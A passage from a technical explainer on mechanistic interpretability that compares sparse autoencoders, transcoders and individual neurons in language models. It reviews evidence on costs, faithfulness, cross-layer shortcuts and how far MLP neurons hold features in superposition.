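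for the neurons of one MLP layer. The neuron dictionary costs four times as much, and it still has only four latents per neuron, compared with 16 per dimension in the stream. Giving the neurons 16 latents each would take 262,144 latents and about 8.6 billion weights, which is more than the whole language model has. At a fixed number of latents per dimension, the cost grows with the square of $d$.

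Pythia 6.9B has 32 layers, so training a dictionary of 65,536 latents for every layer would take about 17 billion weights in total for the residual stream and 69 billion for the MLP neurons. *Scaling Monosemanticity* estimated that finding all the features in all the layers of Claude 3 Sonnet would take much more compute than training the model did.

Training dictionaries on MLP layers takes more resources, but their features may repeat less from layer to layer. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025), citing work by Balagansky and colleagues, reports that SAEs on nearby layers of the stream learn very similar features, while SAEs on nearby MLP layers learn disjoint sets. The similarity in the stream is unsurprising, since each layer adds only a small update to it. The disjoint MLP features are evidence against the simple kind of spreading in the "French" example,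 which would give neighbouring layers a French latent each. They fit more easily with the phrase example, where each layer responds to a different mixture of phrases.

### One dictionary for every layer

If the stream carries features forward unchanged, one dictionary might serve all its layers. Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024), in *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, tested this by training a single SAE on stream vectors from every layer, treating the vector at each layer as a separate example. A 32-layer model then needs the weights of one dictionary instead of 32, but training takes about as much compute as training a separate SAE for each layer on the same text.

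The multi-layer SAEs were trained mainly on Pythia models of 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, with 64 latents per residual stream dimension and 32 active on each vector. Their reconstructions left 8% to 11% of the variance unexplained in these models, compared with 21% in Gemma 2 2B and 30% in Llama 3.2 3B. Replacing the residual stream with its reconstruction at a given layer raised the Pythia models' loss by 0.40 to 0.57 on average. An increase of 0.40 means that the correct next token typically gets about a third less probability. On the smaller models where both kinds were trained, the multi-layer SAE performed about as well as SAEs trained on a single layer.

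Lawson and colleagues expected a latent to switch on when some layer wrote its feature, then stay active through the later layers. They tested this by measuring how widely each latent's activity was spread over layers, using the variance of the layer number. Latents that are each active at only one layer score 0%, and latents with no preference among layers score close to 100%. Over 10 million tokens, the average was between 54% and 88%, and it was generally higher in larger models. But on a single token, the spread was only about 1% to 10% of the same latent's spread over all tokens. A latent might be active at layer 3 on one token and at layer 9 on another, but it was rarely active over a long run of layers on the same token.

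This result seems to contradict the view that the stream is a channel that stores features, but there are other explanations. For example, the direction that represents a feature may change from layer to layer. Lawson and colleagues tried to correct for this with a tuned lens, a learned map from each layer's stream to the final layer's. The lens increased the spread on single tokens, as they had expected, but reduced the spread over all tokens to between 37% and 41%. The overall pattern remained similar.

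The stream vector also grows longer with depth, but the SAE's inputs are scaled to a standard size. A feature of constant strength therefore makes up a shrinking share of the SAE's input, and it can drop out of the 32 largest latents while it is still in the stream. Lawson and colleagues mention the growing size of the layers' updates as a possible obstacle. The experiment shows that an SAE's latents don't persist across layers, but the model's features still might.

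Their method also isn't designed to find features in cross-layer superposition, because the SAE takes input from only one layer at a time. They first tried joining the vectors from all the layers into one long vector, which suits that purpose better. They gave it up because a single set of latents would describe every layer at once, so they couldn't follow how the information changed from layer to layer.

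### Comparing places in the same model

An SAE is usually judged by the variance it leaves unexplained and by how much the model's loss rises when its reconstruction replaces the activations. These two measures can lead to different conclusions about different places in a model.

For example, suppose an MLP layer's output has 5% of the variance of the residual stream, and that SAEs trained on each leave 20% of their input's variance unexplained. Replacing the stream with its SAE's reconstruction introduces an error equal to 20% of the stream's variance, compared with only 1% for replacing the MLP output, because the rest of the stream bypasses the MLP layer. Replacing the stream would normally damage the model's predictions far more, even though the two SAEs reconstruct their inputs equally well.

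In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on the residual stream, MLP outputs and attention outputs of Google's Gemma 3 models. The unexplained variance was roughly comparable at all three, but the loss rose consistently more with SAEs on the stream. This doesn't necessarily mean that the stream is harder to describe.

The ranking was different in Alibaba's Qwen3 models. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on the residual stream, MLP output and attention output of Qwen3-1.7B, with dictionaries of about 16,000 and 65,000 latents and either 80 or 160 active per token. SAEs on the stream and the MLP output preserved the model's predictions better than SAEs on the attention output. In Qwen3-4B, the MLP SAEs had noticeably worse reconstructions in the middle layers but still preserved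 predictions better than the attention SAEs.

He and colleagues suggest that errors in attention outputs do more harm because those outputs depend heavily on context. They trained their attention SAEs after $W_O$, whereas McDougall and colleagues trained theirs before it. The two studies also used different models, dictionary sizes and sparsity levels, so they don't establish a general ranking.

Results also depend on the layer. In Qwen3-1.7B, SAEs trained on the residual stream and on the MLP output preserved the model's predictions best in the first two layers, did much worse over the next few, then gradually improved with depth. Comparing a residual stream SAE from one layer with an MLP SAE from another could therefore favor either one, depending on the layers chosen.

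*Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) directly compares SAEs trained on the MLP output and the residual stream at layer 31, though in OpenVLA, a model that controls robots. The researchers measured how often the robot completed its tasks when the SAE's reconstruction replaced the original activations, and again after they set latents to zero.

| Place | Success with the SAE's reconstruction | Success with latents set to zero |
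|---|---|---|
| MLP output | 0.83 ± 0.17 | 0.75 ± 0.06 |
| Residual stream | 0.67 ± 0.25 | 0.52 ± 0.27 |

The MLP-output SAE interfered less with the robot's behaviour. Removing latents from the residual stream lowered success by about 15 percentage points, compared with about 8 for the MLP output, though the ranges are wide enough that the difference may be partly chance. The researchers used the stream for their main experiments because they wanted edits to change behaviour.

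These comparisons don't include neurons. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) compared neurons with MLP outputs in Gemma 2 by counting how many coordinates are needed to explain a model's behaviour on a task. Neurons gave much smaller explanations than MLP output coordinates and performed about as well as SAE latents. The first result is expected if $W_{\text{out}}$ mixes meaningful neurons into coordinates with no special meaning. The second suggests that neurons are useful units even if many of them are polysemantic, but it doesn't show how many features the layer computes.

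Dictionaries trained at different points in a model also learn different features, so a researcher can't choose between them on reconstruction scores alone. *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words* (2025) found such differences between SAEs trained on the residual stream, the MLP output and the attention output of the same layer.

### Which places the open suites cover

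Training dictionaries for every layer is too expensive for most researchers, and much of the field therefore depends on suites that companies release. One such suite is Gemma Scope 2 (Google DeepMind, 2025), which has SAEs for all five sizes of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. They cover the residual stream, the MLP output and the attention head outputs before $W_O$ at every layer, with about 16,000 or 256,000 latents. Four layers of each model have a wider choice of dictionary sizes, and only the residual stream has dictionaries with a million latents.

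The suite also includes crosscoders, which are SAEs trained on several layers at once. Each latent reads the stream at one layer and helps reconstruct it there and at later layers, so it can represent a feature that several layers build up. McDougall and colleagues initialized the crosscoders from SAEs already trained on single layers. When they combined the latents from different layers, many represented roughly the same concept, so they had to filter out duplicates. This agrees with the claim that dictionaries for different layers of the stream overlap heavily.

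Two newer releases cover Qwen models. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) has SAEs for the residual stream at every layer of seven models, with about 32,000 to 128,000 latents each. For Qwen3-8B, which has 36 layers and a 4,096-dimensional stream, each SAE has 65,536 latents. A set covering every layer has about 19 billion weights, more than twice as many as the model, and the release includes two sets with different sparsity. The suite by He and colleagues covers the stream, the MLP output and the attention output at every layer of Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B, but only the stream in the first nine layers of Qwen3-8B.

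None of these three suites includes SAEs trained on MLP neurons. Their dictionaries can help researchers study features in the residual stream and what each layer adds to it, but their latent counts aren't direct evidence of neuron superposition. Gemma Scope 2 includes transcoders, which predict an MLP layer's output from its input and so describe the layer's computation without decomposing its neuron activations.

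## Do learned substitutes for an MLP layer find more than its neurons show?

Transcoders find some features that no single neuron in a layer detects, such as particular two-word phrases. But in the later layers of recent models, around half of a transcoder's activity comes from latents that closely copy individual neurons, and researchers have struggled to connect the rest to anything the layer does. Transcoders are therefore weaker evidence for neuron superposition than the size of their dictionaries suggests.

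### How a transcoder works

A transcoder is a wide, sparse network that predicts an MLP layer's output from the layer's input. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, developed the method from an idea that other researchers had proposed but not explored. If $h$ is the vector that the layer reads from the residual stream, the transcoder computes

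$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \text{TC}(h) = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

and training minimizes

$$L = \lVert \text{MLP}(h) - \text{TC}(h) \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i$$

These formulas are almost the same as an SAE's, but an SAE reconstructs its own input, while a transcoder has to map the MLP layer's input to its output. The transcoder's latents therefore have to perform the layer's nonlinear computation, and nothing in the formulas refers to the layer's neurons.

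In the earlier example, two neurons write the directions $u$ and $v$ and together detect three phrases. A transcoder could replace them with three latents, one for each phrase, such as $\text{ReLU}(x_{\text{social}} + y_{\text{security}} - 1)$, which writes $u + v$. Only one latent is active on each phrase, and each has a clear meaning. But the replacement isn't exact, because on the unlikely phrase "prime security", the neuron that writes $u$ is active while all three latents stay at 0. The transcoder leaves out the layer's mistakes, so it predicts the layer's output well on ordinary text but badly on text like this.

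Dunefsky and colleagues mainly wanted transcoders for tracing circuits, which are the parts of a model that together produce some behaviour. Suppose latent $i$ has activation $z_i$ and writes the direction $d_i$, and latent $j$ in a later layer reads the direction $e_j$. On the same token, the direct contribution of latent $i$ to the input of latent $j$ is

$$z_i\,(d_i \cdot e_j)$$

If the dot product is 0.4 and latent $i$ has an activation of 3, latent $i$ adds 1.2 to the input of latent $j$, whatever else the text contains. No such fixed weight connects an SAE latent before an MLP layer to one after it, because the effect passes through thousands of neurons whose responses depend on what else is in the input.

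The same calculation works for the token embeddings. For one latent in GPT-2 small, the tokens with the highest dot products included "owsky", "zyk" and "kowski", so it presumably responds to Polish surnames. These dot products can still be interference weights, because they don't depend on whether the two latents are ever active on the same text.

In a blind test, the researchers tried to interpret 50 random latents from a transcoder and 50 from an SAE trained on the same layer's input, in a 410-million-parameter Pythia model. They found a clear pattern in 41 of the transcoder latents and 38 of the SAE latents, a difference too small to favour either. The test didn't include neurons.

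### Replacement models

Replacing all of a model's MLP layers with transcoders produces a replacement model, which still uses the original attention layers. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) built one for an 18-layer language model.

They used a cross-layer transcoder, in which a latent reads the stream at one layer and helps to predict the MLP output of that layer and of every later one. The prediction for layer $\ell$ is

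$$\hat{y}^{(\ell)} = \sum_{k \le \ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{(k \to \ell)} z^{(k)} + b^{(\ell)}$$

where $z^{(k)}$ are the latents that read the stream at layer $k$. This lets a single latent represent a feature in cross-layer superposition. It also takes one decoder for every pair of layers. In Pythia 6.9B, with 65,536 latents per layer, the decoders alone would have about 142 billion weights, compared with 8.6 billion for separate transcoders.

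Goodfire's *replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* distinguishes a full replacement model, which uses the transcoder's predictions unchanged, from a local one, which adds back the transcoder's error at each layer. The local version gives the same outputs as the original model on the text being studied. The open-source tool *circuit-tracer* then calculates the direct effect of each active latent, error and input token on every other latent and on the scores of the possible next tokens. These effects form an attribution graph.

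In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski summarize the 2025 case for learned latents. Ameisen and colleagues found that, with the same number of active units, transcoders reconstructed the layers' outputs and preserved the model's predictions better than neurons did. In automated tests by Paulo and colleagues, learned latents scored as more interpretable than neurons, and transcoder latents as more interpretable than SAE latents.

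### Shortcuts in cross-layer transcoders

An attribution graph describes the replacement model, which may reach the same output as the original through different computations. *Cross-Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits* (Lange et al., 2026) demonstrates this on a two-layer network with hand-set weights. The network's four inputs, $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$, are each 1 or −1, and it computes whether both $a$ differs from $b$ and $c$ differs from $d$. Four neurons in the first layer each detect one possible difference. For example, one computes $\text{ReLU}(a - b - 1)$. A neuron in the second layer adds up their outputs, subtracts 1 and applies ReLU, so it is active only if both pairs differ.

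Lange and colleagues trained a cross-layer transcoder on all 16 possible inputs. It reconstructed both layers perfectly without using any latents in the second layer, because eight latents in the first layer worked as a lookup table and wrote the second layer's output directly. Transcoders trained separately on each layer learned the real second step, which uses the results of the first.

The researchers think the sparsity penalty encourages these shortcuts. The penalty depends on the combined length of the vectors a latent writes, so one latent that writes a vector of length 1 to each of four layers gets a penalty of 2, while four separate latents would get a total of 4. The researchers suggested penalizing each layer's vector separately. A commenter who tried this on Qwen3 models saw little change in how the active latents were spread over layers, so something else may cause the shortcuts.

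The signs of shortcuts in language models are less direct. In GPT-2 small, the cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active latents in the first layer as in later ones, while separate transcoders had similar numbers across layers. In Gemma 2 2B, nearly all the contributions to the top prediction came from latents in the first two layers of the cross-layer transcoder. With separate transcoders, the contributions grew steadily with depth.

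The two methods also led to different explanations of how Gemma 2 2B completes the MIT software licence with the word "sell". Separate transcoders had late-layer latents for lists of present-tense verbs. Suppressing these latents changed the prediction to "selling", and had a similar effect on a made-up licence. The cross-layer transcoder had no counterpart to them, and its graph suggested pure memorization. Lange and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows the true circuit, so the cross-layer explanation could be right. Their toy network also has so few possible inputs that a lookup table is unusually easy to learn.

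Separate transcoders for each layer are safer evidence about neuron superposition than cross-layer transcoders. A latent in a cross-layer transcoder may represent computation that a later layer does, so we can't estimate how many features a layer computes by counting the latents that read from it.

### Circuits made of neurons

Researchers can also trace circuits through the neurons themselves. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Aryaman Arora and colleagues note that Ameisen and colleagues compared their latents only with neurons chosen by how active they were, and did not trace circuits through neurons with the gradient-based method they used for latents.

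Arora and colleagues did this for subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. For example, after "The parents", the model should give "are" a higher score than "is". They estimated how much each neuron contributes to the difference between the two scores, kept the neurons with the largest contributions and fixed the others at their average activations. They measured the result with

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(\text{circuit}) - m(\text{nothing})}{m(\text{model}) - m(\text{nothing})}$$

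where $m$ is the difference in scores and "nothing" means fixing every unit at its average. If the difference is 5 in the full model, 1 with nothing left and 4.6 with only the circuit, the faithfulness is 0.9.

About 200 neurons gave almost perfect faithfulness, and holding only those neurons fixed removed almost all of the behaviour. As with Gemma 2, circuits made from coordinates of the MLP output had to be much larger, here by a factor of about 100. With an older way of estimating contributions, neurons needed somewhat larger circuits than SAE latents. A newer method, RelP, which treats the nonlinearities as linear around each input, removed that difference.

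The same approach found neurons for the steps of a longer inference. To name the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model has to get from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin. From the 257 neurons that tracing selected, the researchers picked 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Suppressing the Texas group made the model name the capital of another state. One neuron had a consistent role across 50 such questions, and changing its activation could make the model answer most of them with the state instead of the capital.

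Small circuits are compatible with neuron superposition, though, because a neuron that matters for one task may have other roles in other tasks. The three neurons that together identify "social security" would form a small circuit, even though each responds to many other phrases. In the Texas circuit, one of the neurons that promoted "Austin" had the description "words ending in 'un'".

A broader comparison by Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, reached similar results. They treated neurons as SAE latents by ignoring the neurons' weaker activations. Shabalin and Piotrowski report that these neurons could match learned dictionaries on standard benchmarks. They give this finding and the circuit results as their reason for asking what transcoders add.

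### Latents that copy neurons

Shabalin and Piotrowski compared transcoders with the neurons of gated MLP layers, which most recent open models use. In these layers, a neuron's activation is the product of two readings of the stream:

$$a = \sigma(w_{\text{gate}} \cdot h)\,(w_{\text{up}} \cdot h)$$

The first factor is rarely far below zero, but the second can have either sign, so the neuron can be strongly positive or strongly negative. The researchers show that strong positive activations respond mostly to the direction $w_{\text{up}} + w_{\text{gate}}$, and strong negative ones to $w_{\text{up}} - w_{\text{gate}}$. They therefore count each neuron as two units, one for each sign. Gemma 3 4B has 10,240 neurons per layer, which gives 20,480 units per layer.

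They call a transcoder latent a neuron feature if its read and write directions both closely match those of a single unit, with a cosine similarity cutoff of 0.6 or 0.7 depending on the analysis. Matches this close are practically impossible by chance, because a random direction in Gemma 3 4B's 2,560-dimensional stream would typically have a similarity below 0.1 with even the closest of the 20,480 units.

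Across 13 open transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models, neuron features were a minority of the dictionary but accounted for much of the activity in later layers. For the Gemma 3 transcoders with 262,144 latents, the figures depend a lot on the layers and the cutoff.

| Model | Neurons per layer | Neuron features, one layer | Share of activations, one layer (cutoff 0.6) | Share of activations, average of later half (cutoff 0.7) |
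|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 6,912 | 15,000 | 57.9% | 48% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 10,240 | 23,000 | 63.8% | 53% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 15,360 | 41,000 | 73.7% | 43% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 21,504 | 97,000 | 82.8% | 55% |

The single layer is two thirds of the way through each model. The figure rises from 57.9% to 82.8% at that layer, but the averages show no steady trend with size. The researchers attribute the growing number of neuron features to the larger models having more neurons. But the 27B model has about twice as many neurons per layer as the 4B model and four times as many neuron features, so many of the neurons must each be shared by several latents.

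Neuron features also behave like their neurons. For a typical neuron feature, the neuron's activation predicts almost perfectly whether the latent is active, though it predicts poorly for about 29% of the sampled pairs. The latents are active about a third as often as their neurons, so each covers only part of what activates its neuron.

The pattern appears in SAEs as well as transcoders. In two SAEs trained on an MLP layer's output in Gemma 3 4B, about 4% of latents partly matched a single neuron's output column (using a cutoff of 0.5), and these latents accounted for 19% of the activity.

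Shabalin and Piotrowski also studied a group of 28 neurons that another study had found to be responsible for addition in Llama 3.1 8B. In one transcoder, 87 latents wrote to the same part of the stream, and removing them all lowered the model's accuracy at addition from 94.3% to 30.6%. Removing only the 63 that closely matched a neuron lowered it to 75.2%, and removing only the other 24 had no noticeable effect. Because removing all 87 lowered accuracy far more than removing the 63, the 24 probably carry part of the neurons' effect, though the researchers regard them as artifacts of training.

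### Do the other latents describe the layer?

Most latents in a large dictionary don't match any neuron. They could still be features, because a layer with neuron superposition would spread a feature over several neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested whether these latents correspond to anything in the layer by comparing how the transcoder and the layer respond to small changes in their input.

The Jacobian is the matrix that describes this response. In the example where two neurons gave identical outputs on four inputs, their Jacobians would distinguish them. With every feature present, the original neuron responds to A with a slope of 1, while the other neuron, which also reads C, responds with a slope of 0.5. For a whole layer and its transcoder, the matrices are

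$$J_{\text{MLP}} = \sum_j c_j\, g_j^T, \qquad J_{\text{TC}} = \sum_{i\ \text{active}} d_i\, e_i^T$$

where $c_j$ is the output column of neuron $j$ and $g_j$ is the direction in the input to which it currently responds. The cosine similarity between the two matrices was about 0.3 for a transcoder on a late layer of Gemma 3 4B. Neuron features alone gave the same 0.3, and all the other latents together reached only about 0.05.

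Part of this result follows from the definition, since a latent that copies a neuron contributes nearly the same term as that neuron. But a latent that correctly combined several neurons should also do well. Suppose three neurons each respond to "social security" and to one other phrase, and a latent reads only "social security" and writes the sum of their outputs. Its writing direction has a similarity of 0.58 with each neuron's, so it isn't a neuron feature. Its similarity to the three neurons' combined Jacobian is 0.71. If most of the remaining latents were like this, they should reach far more than 0.05 together. (The definition is also slightly generous, because a latent that combined only two such neurons would score 0.71 with each and could count as a neuron feature.)

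The researchers then trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting weights. They counted a latent as stable if the other transcoder had a close match for it. With a common top-k method, a dictionary of about 32,000 latents had 9,800 stable ones, and a dictionary of a million had about 22,000. The larger count is close to the 20,480 units that the layer's neurons provide, but only about 10,500 of those stable latents were neuron features. Stable latents accounted for 14% of the activity in the larger dictionary, and the rest came from latents that a second training run wouldn't reproduce.

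The count was very different for JumpReLU transcoders, which are trained by a different method and give each latent its own activation threshold. About 67,000 of their 262,000 latents were stable, and only 13,000 of those were neuron features. That is more than six stable latents per neuron, which would suggest a lot of neuron superposition if each latent matched something the layer computes. But the latents could also be stable because both transcoders read the same residual stream, which already holds many features. Shabalin and Piotrowski do not explain this set.

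The starting weights had a similar influence. With the top-k method, latents that weren't neuron features typically stayed fairly close to their random starting directions, with a median similarity of 0.48. With JumpReLU, most active latents moved a long way. When latents started at neuron directions instead, 92% still read a direction near a neuron's after training, compared with 11% from a random start. Because top-k latents tend to stay where they start, the 92% result is weak evidence that neurons are the best directions.

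Finally, they used the neurons as a replacement model by keeping only the most active units in each layer. This worked badly at first, and in Gemma 3 4B the reconstruction was worse than always guessing the average output. Once they added a trained linear map after the pruned layer, the model's predictions stayed closer to the original's than they did with transcoders, as measured by KL divergence, which quantifies the difference between two probability distributions. The reconstruction error was still larger than the transcoders', so some of what transcoders reconstruct seems to matter little for the model's predictions.

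This comparison favours the neurons because the researchers trained the linear map partly to minimize KL divergence, and they describe no such tuning for the transcoders.

### Phrases, colours and weaker activations

The strongest evidence that transcoders find more than neurons show comes from a test on 1,500 two-word phrases, such as "social security" and "public health". Following a design by Gurnee and colleagues, Shabalin and Piotrowski trained probes to distinguish each phrase from text that contained only one of its words. They took the best single unit for each phrase from the first six layers and checked whether the text that activated it most strongly contained the phrase. In Gemma 3 4B, the text contained the phrase in 75.6% of cases for transcoder latents and in none for neurons.

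The neurons still carried the information. In the first layer, a single neuron separated the two kinds of text with an AUC of 0.89, meaning it ranked a random example of the phrase above a random counterexample 89% of the time. With eight neurons the AUC was 0.99, about the same as a single latent. Gurnee and colleagues found the same pattern in Pythia, where small groups of neurons identified phrases that no single neuron did.

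However, the 75.6% depends heavily on the transcoder. In Qwen3 4B, the figure was 21.7% for a transcoder trained so that shorter versions of its dictionary also work, and 2.6% for an ordinary top-k transcoder with the same AUC. A latent can also detect a phrase by itself, because it reads the stream and has its own nonlinearity. The test therefore doesn't establish that the layer has a feature for each phrase. The researchers say they are unsure how far the model really represents the features that transcoders find beyond its neurons.

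Neuron features are also rarer in early layers, where Gurnee and colleagues suspected the most superposition. In Gemma 3 4B, they accounted for 22% of the activity in the first half of the model and 53% in the second. Most of the other transcoders showed a similar difference, but in Qwen3 1.7B the share was larger in the first half. The researchers also suggest that early-layer neurons may be more polysemantic, which would make transcoders less likely to copy them.

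Individual neurons have clear meanings mainly when they are very active. In a test of this, a language model saw ten pieces of text for each of two units and had to match another piece to one of them. It did about as well for neurons as for transcoder latents when the texts came from only the strongest activations, but noticeably worse for neurons when they came from the whole range.

In one case, a transcoder separated meanings that neurons mix. When Gemma 3 4B translated the Russian word for "red", three neurons in layer 22 were involved. One also responded to "transparent", another to colours in general, and the third to similar-sounding words such as "ted" and "teddy". One of the researchers' own transcoders had two latents that responded only to "red". Four neurons reproduced one latent's writing direction with a similarity of 0.85, compared with 0.73 for the best neuron alone. But in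 the public Gemma Scope transcoder, only latents that copied the three neurons appeared in the circuit, and at least one of them mixed "red" and "transparent" as its neuron did. So how polysemantic the layer looked depended on the transcoder.

### How much this counts against neuron superposition

Counting each neuron as two units, one for each sign, already allows for some superposition. If a neuron's strong positive and strong negative activations represent different features, the layer has two features along one axis, as the smallest toy model of storage did with opposite directions. If this were true of every neuron in a layer of Gemma 3 4B, the layer would compute 20,480 features with 10,240 neurons, and each feature would still match a single unit.

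The fact that pruned neurons can replace the layer doesn't rule out further sharing either. For example, "social security" might activate two neurons and "prime factors" only one of them. If pruning keeps these neurons because they are among the strongest, later layers can distinguish the phrases just as in the original model. The full set of neurons always reproduces the layer exactly, whether or not any of them has a single meaning.

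Leaving out weak activations is a larger gap. Gurnee and colleagues' neurons for "social security" sometimes responded more strongly to other phrases, so a feature in superposition may depend on moderate activations, which are lost when only the strongest units are kept. Shabalin and Piotrowski describe only neurons' strong, sparse activations and suspect that the weaker ones may be just as interpretable.

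They also tested faithfulness only through the Jacobian, which describes how the output responds to small changes in the input. They didn't check whether transcoders respond correctly to larger interventions, such as removing a feature from the stream. Their main results come from mostly English text and base models of 1 to 27 billion parameters, which haven't been further trained to act as assistants. They are uncertain what their results imply for computation in superposition. They doubt that dictionary learning can resolve superposition among the neurons of a single layer, but they don't claim that such superposition is absent.

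These results weaken the argument for neuron superposition based on transcoder size. A transcoder with 20 times as many latents as the layer has neurons has not necessarily found features that the neurons share, because many of its most active latents copy single neurons, and the number of other latents that recur depends on the training method. The phrase test and the "red" example are still evidence that neurons share features, though the phrase test's results are clearest in early layers and "red" is a single case.

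The comparison may change for mixture-of-experts models, which divide each MLP layer into many small networks called experts and use only a few of them per token. A layer of Qwen3.5 35B has 131,584 neurons and uses at most 4,608 of them per token. A transcoder with 262,144 latents has only about two per neuron, so it has little room to find anything beyond the neurons. When Shabalin and Piotrowski trained one with the standard method, its latents matched only about a quarter of the neurons. In Gemma 4 26B, another mixture-of-experts model, the best neuron's strongest example contained the target phrase 20% of the time, far more often than in the ordinary models they tested.

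*Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) cites further evidence of sparse computation by neurons in a mixture-of-experts model, Qwen3.6 35B. It also cites a proposal by Cammarata (2026) that much apparent polysemanticity comes from neurons generalizing repeatedly over related patterns. If so, some neurons that seem to mix several features have one broad meaning that researchers haven't recognized, and a layer may compute fewer separate features than its transcoder's latents suggest.
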